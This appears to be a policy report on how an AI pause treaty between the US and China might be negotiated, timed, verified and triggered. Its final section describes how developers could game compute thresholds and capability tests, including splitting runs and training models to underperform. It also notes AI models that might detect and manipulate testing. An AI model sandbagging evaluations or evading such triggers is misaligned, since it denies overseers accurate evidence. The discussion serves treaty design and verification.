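If two states are evenly matched, both sign. If one has an 80 per cent chance of leading and the other 20 per cent, the likely leader refuses, even though signing would produce a combined gain of 2. The other state could persuade it to sign by offering compensation worth between 2.6 and 4.6, perhaps as a trade concession.

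A government's decision to sign depends on its chance of leading when the limit applies. Governments sign a shelf-ready draft just before the limit applies, so they already know who is ahead. With a conditional commitment, the limit may be years away, and today's leader could have lost its lead by then. The likely leader also expects to lose less, because the trigger may never occur. If the trigger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, that state's expected loss falls from 2.6 to 0.13. It still refuses to sign without compensation, but it needs very little.

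### The size of the American lead

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, using a 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI. Emberson found that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023. Such comparisons cover only released models.

If a pause began tomorrow, the United States would almost certainly be the leader and, in the invented example, would lose close to 5. If the trigger were five years away, an American official might put the country's chance of still leading at 60 per cent. The expected loss would then be 0.2, and a small concession would make up for it.

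American leaders seem to see little uncertainty about who will lead in AI. President Trump said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips, as AsiaOne reported. A government this confident will expect to lose from a pause no matter when the pause starts.

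In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who think China would win the race if America slowed down overestimate what Beijing can do. The title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, slowing down is safer for the United States than many in Washington suppose. But a large American lead also makes a joint pause look less attractive to the United States, which would be giving up more than China. Vagle's argument therefore supports American restraint more than it supports a treaty.

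A narrow gap should make both sides more willing to sign. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish, whose opponent still has ten miles to go, should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. The same reasoning applies to countries that fear domination more than they want to dominate. The table leaves out this fear, so it may understate how willing evenly matched states are to sign.

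Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, for instance because AI speeds up economic growth or its own development. A country far ahead has even more reason to race, while two level countries gain little from small advances that the other can match. In the invented example, the leader's loss of 10 would grow with its lead. This is a reason to negotiate early, or whenever the gap narrows.

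### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump said on September 26 that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to hoaxes. He also rejected working with China on AI, arguing that a leader does not open up to its rival. Earlier that month, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

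The administration has been more flexible about rules that leave the US lead intact. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. That fits the invented example, since a country that knows it is ahead can still accept a rule that puts it at almost no disadvantage.

China's government does not object to AI regulation in principle, but it worries that foreigners could use limits to hold China back. It enforces strict laws on AI content and data at home, as The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes, and Xi has called for coordination on safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a social media account, affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that warned safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Chinese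 experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to stop both want to preserve US dominance. Sputnik is Russian state media and was drawing on a Chinese state newspaper, so its report is better evidence of the official line than of Chinese leaders' private views.

Beijing may also take a different view of the Cold War precedents that appeal to Americans. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

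Neither the US nor China would sign a pause today. Their September summit produced only a dialogue and an incident channel, and García Herrero (2026) concluded from it, in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, that neither government intends to slow down. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

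The United States and China object to a pause for reasons that are hard to reconcile in one treaty. Freezing both countries where they are would protect the American lead and confirm China's fear, while letting China catch up first would mean the United States giving up the lead it most wants to keep.

### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal.

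Their argument exposes a weakness in the invented example, where the country that is behind always gains from a pause. Suppose being fixed in second place is worth −8 to China instead of 2. The pause is then worth 5 − 8 = −3 to China, so China refuses. If refusing would bring American pressure worth −4 to China, signing becomes the better choice. China would have to believe that the pressure will come if it refuses and stop if it signs.

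The United States could try to restrict China's supply of chips or its wider trade, but there are good objections to both. China has been trying to do without American chips. Bessent said it had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip it can buy under licence. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reported in 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. If Chinese chipmakers really are many years behind, losing foreign chips would still hurt China, but Beijing already seems willing to accept considerable harm for the sake of independence. Washington can also no longer threaten restrictions it has already imposed, only offer to lift them.

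Wider trade pressure risks retaliation. While trade talks were stalled in 2025, American farmers lost billions of dollars in soybean sales to China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of disrupted trade was already changing American chip policy. If so, China may doubt that Washington would carry out a larger threat.

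Thorbecke objects to the whole method because he thinks safety talks must be insulated from the economic contest. A threat to hold China back would seem to confirm the suspicion that AI safety is a means of containment. China might still sign, but a government that signed under pressure would look for a way out when the trigger occurred.

Washington could instead offer terms that do not keep China in second place. In 2025 Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint frontier AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally, and both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Trump's refusal to "integrate" with China rules this out for now. A more limited agreement would need less compensation. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would accept "modest constraints"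 on American capabilities in return for some constraints on China's.

### When restraint is rational

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, a 2026 article on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on what a country would gain by racing while others held back.

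Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 6, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might lose control of what it builds, each should hold back when the other does.

The second version is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. This matches Wagman's condition that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Inspections could give both sides that confidence.

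Whether governments would sign depends mainly on whether they believe racing alone has a payoff of 3 or 6. Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks the prize is large and the danger small, and someone who believes that has no reason to accept Martin and Kelly's conclusion. Evidence about the danger would persuade such a leader more than better game theory would.

The cooperative goal in Babic and Wong's stag hunt is also more modest than a pause. It includes preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one country overestimates the threat from the other. An incident channel could help prevent such mistakes without limiting any country's AI.

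### The US Senate

Even if a US president wanted a treaty to establish a pause, the Constitution would require two thirds of the senators present to consent to it, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. Five months before negotiators adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that limited American emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Senators would almost certainly ask that an AI treaty limiting the United States also set commitments for China in the same period.

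The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. The Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests and worried that American weapons would become less reliable without testing. An AI treaty would face similar doubts about verification and worries about losing an advantage.

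Senators might accept a conditional commitment more readily than an immediate pause, because its costs are uncertain and probably distant. But they would have to agree in advance to shut down leading American projects, and the timing might depend on a panel of experts. A shelf-ready draft would reach them when both the danger and the costs were clearer.

Instead of seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with the five-year freeze on missile launchers. The president usually needs no vote for modest agreements, such as an incident channel. But the next president can easily abandon an agreement that rests on presidential authority alone, and China's leaders know this. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party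 controls the committee, so the party's leadership effectively decides.

### Who has to join first

A participation condition can answer part of the Senate's objection, because the United States would not be bound until China was. It can also give some states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the other countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005,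 more than seven years after its adoption.

The test-ban treaty has a stricter condition, since it takes effect only if 44 specific states all ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The treaty is therefore still not in force, although more than 170 countries have ratified it.

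Reluctant states may feel pressure to join a treaty if they cannot block the condition that brings it into effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, and the 65th did so in October 1996. States that missed the deadline would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate and would later have faced limits on trade in some chemicals. The US Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, and the United States and China both ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. However, the United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Its chemical industry also supported the treaty, whereas leading AI companies would have much more to lose from a pause.

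If an AI treaty took effect only once its members held a set share of the world's AI chips, its drafters would have to check which countries could block it. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 per cent of the chips, China 15 and everyone else 15. The United States alone could meet a threshold of 55 per cent. At 80 per cent the treaty could take effect without China, and at 90 per cent it would need both powers and some others. A limit on the largest training runs makes little sense to either power unless it binds the other, so it would be simpler to require both by name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also treats both as indispensable, and favours having few decision-makers so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

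Most other governments should be easier to persuade. In the original example, a state with no chance of leading gains 7 from a pause. But its signature would slow the leaders only if it controlled something they needed. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential chips or chip-making equipment, so they matter much more than they would for their AI models alone. Their companies would lose sales during a pause, and a treaty might have to compensate them. Other governments might hesitate because a pause that the two powers control would leave everyone else dependent on them.

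### What a shock would change

Young argued that outside shocks often break deadlocks in negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about the nuclear agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis. It adds that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience and are far less likely to accept constraints on their AI development than they were to promise human control of nuclear weapons.

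But the first atomic bombs were an even greater shock, and the attempt to put them under international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It had none, so the American plan would have left it behind while inspectors examined its industry. Both governments understood the danger, but they also knew the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

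In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model gave Americans a smaller shock when it appeared to show that China had caught up. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, this should have made a truce more attractive, but they recount that many Americans called for their country to race harder.

In the invented example, if a serious accident doubles the shared benefit of a pause from 5 to 10, a state with probability p of leading expects 12 − 12p, and even one with an 80 per cent chance of leading gains 2.4. If a breakthrough instead doubles the leader's cost from 10 to 20, a state expects 7 − 22p, and even one with a 50 per cent chance loses 4. A breakthrough also shows everyone who is ahead, which removes the veil of uncertainty. An AI system escaping its developer's control could be both an accident and a breakthrough. With both numbers doubled, evenly matched states would still sign, but a state with an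 80 per cent chance of leading would lose 5.6.

The cause of the shock would matter too. If both governments saw an accident as a failure of AI, they would have a shared reason to act. If one suspected the other of an attack, or blamed it for carelessness, it would probably respond with sanctions or tighter chip controls. COVID-19 endangered both countries, but relations worsened as each government blamed the other.

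The incidents of summer 2026 were too mild to change the American position. Several AI companies called for a slower pace, but Trump dismissed the idea in September. Nobody knows how severe an accident would have to be to change his mind.

A shelf-ready draft is therefore most likely to be signed after an accident that frightens both powers without giving either a new advantage. It would probably remain unsigned after a breakthrough by one country. Its drafters could prepare several versions of the compensation, since they cannot know who will be leading or by how much.

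Governments will probably find a conditional commitment easiest to sign while the lead in AI is small or likely to pass to another country. In late 2026, Washington doesn't believe either is true. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States may not sign until a new president takes office in January 2029. It could sign sooner if its lead narrowed, or if a minor accident raised fears in Washington without showing that America was certain to stay ahead.

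Small agreements can proceed now because they do not threaten the American lead and seldom need Senate approval. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There, they could decide what their officials must report through the incident channel. They could also say publicly that pacing AI development is at least a possibility. According to the Center for American Progress, key groups may not engage with the idea until one of the two governments does so.

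## How long each approach takes to bring limits into force

Governments' willingness to limit AI after a shock might last only a few months, so a slow agreement could be ready too late. The delay that matters runs until states are carrying out their obligations, not just until they adopt a treaty.

Governments brought a new treaty into force six months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and activated an old law eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nearly seven years after COVID-19 began, they still have no pandemic treaty in force. Having a text ready explains only part of this difference in speed.

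### The nuclear accident conventions

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. On May 21 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have government experts draft two agreements, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Experts from 62 states began work on July 21 and agreed on both texts by August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on September 26, five months after the accident. The Early Notification Convention entered into force on October 27 and the Assistance Convention in February 1987.

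The experts could work from guidelines the IAEA had already published on emergency assistance in 1984 (INFCIRC/310) and on reporting and information exchange in 1985 (INFCIRC/321). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that governments wanted advisory rules first because a treaty would take time, and thought negotiators might later use the rules for one.

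But governments had gone two decades without a treaty even though they had drafts. The IAEA circulated model assistance agreements in 1967, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. In the same period, its members decided that a binding agreement among many states was unattainable. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States led only to the guidelines.

The guidelines probably saved the experts weeks of work on definitions and procedures, but they did not settle whether states had to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of such accidents. He then accepted an article under which states "may" report other accidents, which allowed the experts to reach consensus.

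The conventions were also easy to bring into force and required little of the states that joined. Each needed only three states to consent, which they could do by signature alone. A state has to warn others about an accident that could affect them, but it can decide whether to send help. Sweden's expert called the terms "rather general" and expected neighbouring countries to work out details, such as exact trigger levels, among themselves.

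The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a more demanding treaty, took much longer to enter into force after the Chernobyl accident. It requires states to regulate their nuclear power plants and submit reports for other members to review. States adopted it in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. A pause in frontier AI would require the leading countries to give up far more than either kind of nuclear obligation.

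### The Temporary Protection Directive

The European Union's Temporary Protection Directive closely resembles a conditional commitment. EU governments adopted it in 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It requires them to protect displaced people immediately, without first deciding each person's asylum claim, but only after their ministers vote in the Council that there is a "mass influx".

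The Council did not activate the directive when more than a million people reached Europe in 2015, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. SIEPS (2022), a Swedish institute for European policy studies, called the directive a "sleeping beauty".

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Home affairs ministers called for activation of the EU's Temporary Protection Directive on February 27, and the European Commission proposed it on March 2. The Council adopted the decision unanimously on March 4, and it took effect the same day. The European Policy Centre's *Unseen unity in the EU's migration policies* (2022) contrasted this speed with the seven years governments had spent failing to agree on asylum reform.

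Those eight days were enough because the old text already set out what protection people would receive and how the Council would vote, and member states had been required to put it into national law by the end of 2002. Ministers could hardly have negotiated all this in a week.

However, EU governments had the same text in 2015 and did not use it, so the difference in 2022 must have been political. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) point out that the Temporary Protection Directive's term "mass influx" is so vague that using the directive is essentially a political decision. *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated* (Chernenko and Westlund, 2026) found that governments justified their choice in 2022 mainly by solidarity, humanitarian need and political responsibility towards Ukraine. In 2015 they were quarrelling over how to share responsibility for refugees.

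Activation was also less of a concession in 2022. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, so a refusal would not have kept them out. The governments agreed not to use a rule that let them send people back to the member state that first gave them protection.

The parties to an AI treaty with a similarly vague trigger could start a pause within days, or choose not to use the trigger.

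### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020. Its members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, almost two years later. Negotiators finished the main text on April 16, 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement on May 20.

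The pandemic agreement does not yet bind any state. NPR reported in *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that members got it adopted by postponing the most contentious details. Contrary to the headline, states cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the medical products developed from them. After that, 60 states must ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

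Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and met again in November. A co-chair said they had made considerable progress on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States has left the WHO and is not taking part.

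Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, countries must still ratify the Pandemic Agreement. WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

A ready draft might have shortened the two years before talks began and the more than three years negotiators spent on the main text, but it probably would not have resolved the dispute over the annex. Poorer countries want guaranteed access to vaccines and drugs in return for sharing pathogens, while richer ones fear that conditions on the data would slow research. They disagree even though they have a working model in the similar exchange that WHO already runs for influenza.

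The sense of alarm has also faded. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after a round of talks in September 2026, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Governments that adopted an AI treaty but left the division of costs to an annex could end up in the same position.

WHO's members had more success amending an existing treaty. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most members in September 2025. Members did not have to ratify the amendments, because the regulations bind any member that does not opt out in time. A step-by-step agreement on AI could include the same rule.

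### How fast AI would move in the meantime

Even if diplomats completed a treaty as quickly as they did after Chernobyl, in six months, a developer that matched the four-month construction record mentioned earlier could build a frontier data centre in that time. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

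These figures matter most if a treaty's limit is so high that only a new frontier data centre could break it. Finke notes that construction could be quicker if the limit covers smaller sites. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheater would not need to build anything. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the ceiling in about 12 days, and many existing data centres have more chips than that.

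Capabilities also grow during negotiations. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. They found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents could complete tasks 1.8 times as long after six months and 16 times as long after 28 months. Progress may now be faster, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025.

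### A pause, stage by stage

The table below uses past negotiating times to estimate how long each approach would take to bring a pause on large training runs into force. It assumes that the conditional commitment is already in force when the shock comes, and that parties to a step-by-step agreement have a working treaty but no text for a pause.

| Stage | Shelf-ready draft | Conditional commitment | Step-by-step agreement | Evidence |
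|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a text with a pause | 5–9 months | Already complete | 28–64 months | IAEA on the nuclear accident conventions; the 1963 test ban; the Montreal Protocol; IISD on the Pandemic Agreement |
| Ratify and bring into force | 1–16 months | Already complete | 1–16 months | Watanabe on the Early Notification Convention; the Montreal Protocol |
| Activate | Not needed | 8–30 days, or never | Not needed | The EU directive; UN sanctions on Iran |
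| **Total legal time** | **6–25 months** | **8–30 days, or never** | **29–80 months** | Sum of the rows above |
| Prepare inspectors, if nobody has started | 6 months–4 years | 6 months–4 years | 6 months–4 years | US–Soviet missile inspections; the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The nine-month figure for a shelf-ready draft comes from the partial test ban. Britain and the United States presented a draft in August 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. They and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow.

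The Montreal Protocol sets the low end of the ranges for a step-by-step agreement. States adopted it 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole and brought it into force 16 months later. The Pandemic Agreement took 64 months from the COVID-19 emergency declaration to the adoption of its main text.

Activation took eight days in the EU's case and 30 days under the "snapback" procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025.

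These timings are rough guides taken from a few cases, most of which ended in a treaty. Talks could fail at any stage, as they did when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy. The United States and China might move faster than dozens of states would, especially if they applied the pause provisionally on signature. But they might take longer than the states in these cases, because they would give up more by pausing.

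A conditional commitment is this fast only if it is already in force when the shock comes. If it isn't, its parties have little more than a shelf-ready draft. Parties to a step-by-step agreement could follow the shelf-ready timetable if they also kept a draft pause ready, and they would already have a forum and staff.

Delay can also make the limit too weak. Scher and colleagues expect compute needs to fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling written at the start of a 25-month process would be about ten times too high by the time it applied. If a conditional commitment took five years to take effect, its ceiling would be more than 200 times too high. Both kinds of text need a way to update the ceiling without a new round of ratification.

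### Inspectors and chip records

Verification could take longer than the legal process, whichever approach governments choose. Even the Early Notification Convention, which mainly requires governments to pass on information, had no operations manual until January 1989, more than two years after it entered into force.

A government can set up an inspectorate within months. The United States created an agency for on-site inspections in January 1988, weeks after signing a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Its inspectors began work in the Soviet Union that July. But the two countries had already exchanged lists of their missiles and where they were located, and had spent years watching each other's forces by satellite.

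The Chemical Weapons Convention had a longer preparation period, and it shows how governments can use the time before a treaty takes effect. States opened it for signature in January 1993 and set up a commission to prepare for inspections. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, and inspections began within weeks. Slow ratification accounts for much of the wait, so the four years in the table don't measure how long inspectors need to train.

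AI inspectors would need unusual skills, because they would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would also need enough time at each site. If, for example, 100 inspectors worked in teams of five and each team spent a week at each data centre it visited, they would need 50 weeks to visit 1,000 sites once.

Chip records could take even longer to compile. A treaty can require factories to register new chips from its first day, but many older ones have already passed through resellers, cloud companies or smugglers. Inspectors would have to trace these one owner at a time. Suppose the world has ten million chips as powerful as an H100 and inspectors can't account for 1 per cent of them. Those 100,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under three hours if someone gathered them in one place.

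Checking past production against what remains can take years, even when the government cooperates. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors spent about two years comparing the old production records of its nuclear programme with the nuclear material that remained. They had only a few plants to examine, whereas AI chips are spread across many countries and owners.

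A pause can begin before all this work is finished. Companies can stop a training run almost immediately, and governments could send observers to the largest known data centres while they looked for smaller ones. The observers could check power use and confirm that the runs had stopped. They could not rule out secret training elsewhere, so a government that distrusted its rival might not keep the pause for long.

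A conditional commitment would therefore lose much of its advantage in speed if its inspection articles lay dormant along with its pause. The parties could activate the pause in eight days and then wait a year or more to learn whether the others were keeping it. This is another reason to start inspections when the treaty enters into force. Parties to a step-by-step agreement could also train staff and trace chips in advance if the agreement covered data centres and chips as well as accidents. Governments that rely on a shelf-ready draft would have to begin this work separately.

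## Measuring capability triggers and how they can be gamed

Parties can activate a conditional commitment within days only if they can tell that its trigger has occurred. For a capability trigger, they have to measure an AI system or the company building it, and a company that would have to stop has good reason to keep the result low.

Drafters can choose from four measures: the compute used in training, the system's test results, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and expert judgement. Compute is the easiest to check but the weakest indicator of danger.

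### Training compute

The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of 100,000, and the largest current models probably exceed all of them:

| Source of the threshold | Threshold (FLOP) | How far a model of 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty (regulation) | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 times |
| Tolga Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | 10,000 times |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 times |
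| The campaign group PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 100 times |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order; California's vetoed bill SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | 10 times |

The last column uses 10²⁷ FLOP because one outside estimate puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos model at about that level. The estimate is a guess based on the company's total computing power, though the long-run growth of training compute gives about the same figure. Most of these thresholds were meant for deciding which models need oversight, so it does not matter that current models exceed them. But a government that wanted a pause to stay dormant for now would have to set its trigger higher than any of these thresholds.

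Such a trigger would go out of date as quickly as a fixed ceiling. If a treaty set it at 10²⁸ FLOP, and compute needs fell threefold a year as Scher and colleagues expect, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years, without trying to evade the treaty. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is more often than most treaty bodies can meet.

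A developer could also stay below the threshold on purpose. It could split one large project into several smaller runs and combine the results, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Or it could shift computation from training to use by letting a modest-sized model work on each problem for much longer. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count computation during use.

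A treaty could treat related runs as one and count all the computation that goes into improving a model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already does this by including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Counting ordinary use would be a mistake, because a harmless chatbot with a billion users would eventually cross any threshold. The treaty could count only the computation that a developer uses for its own research, but inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

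The other physical measures are no better. Scholefield and colleagues report that a model's design is hard to quantify and that researchers have no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. PauseAI's threshold also covers models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but that model dates from 2023.

### Test results

Tests measure the capability directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself to another computer. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

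A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. A developer that wants a low result can leave the capability untested, test an early version, or give the model too little time and too few tools. It could also train the model to do badly on the questions testers are expected to ask, without removing the underlying ability. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them.

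An AI model might do the same without its developer telling it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether they have tampered with the evidence.

Tests can become less useful even when no one games them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that the best models now get close to full marks on many tests, so the tests no longer show how much better a new model is.

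The most useful rule a treaty could adopt is to count a missing test result as a positive one. Without this rule, companies would benefit from not testing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found a small error of the opposite kind, in which the summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it.

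Evaluators should also choose the tests themselves, keep some secret, and have the right to retrain a model to bring out any hidden abilities. They would need to repeat the tests after release, because users find new ways to get more out of a model. All this requires deep access to the model, which China is unlikely to give foreigners and American companies would resist too.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

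Many researchers worry most about AI that improves AI, because progress could then outrun any safeguards. Anthropic's policy contains the most detailed attempt to turn this worry into a threshold. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

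- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

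Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81.

This is far more demanding than doubling the speed of the researchers. If compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, so the company has to make three years' algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI does not give them more of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, researchers would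 have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra puts the required speed-up today at perhaps tenfold, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Different measures of the same company can therefore produce very different results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, researchers' effective output had more than doubled, though some colleagues disagreed. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A treaty clause triggered when AI had "doubled the speed of research" would have taken effect months earlier under some of these measures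 than under others.

Staff surveys are a particularly poor basis for a trigger. A METR survey (2026) distinguished how much faster people worked from how much more value they produced. Speed can overstate the benefit because people also use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. If a pause depended on the answers, employees who wanted to keep working could also lower their estimates.

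### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration of the company's research below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

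METR, which saw both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

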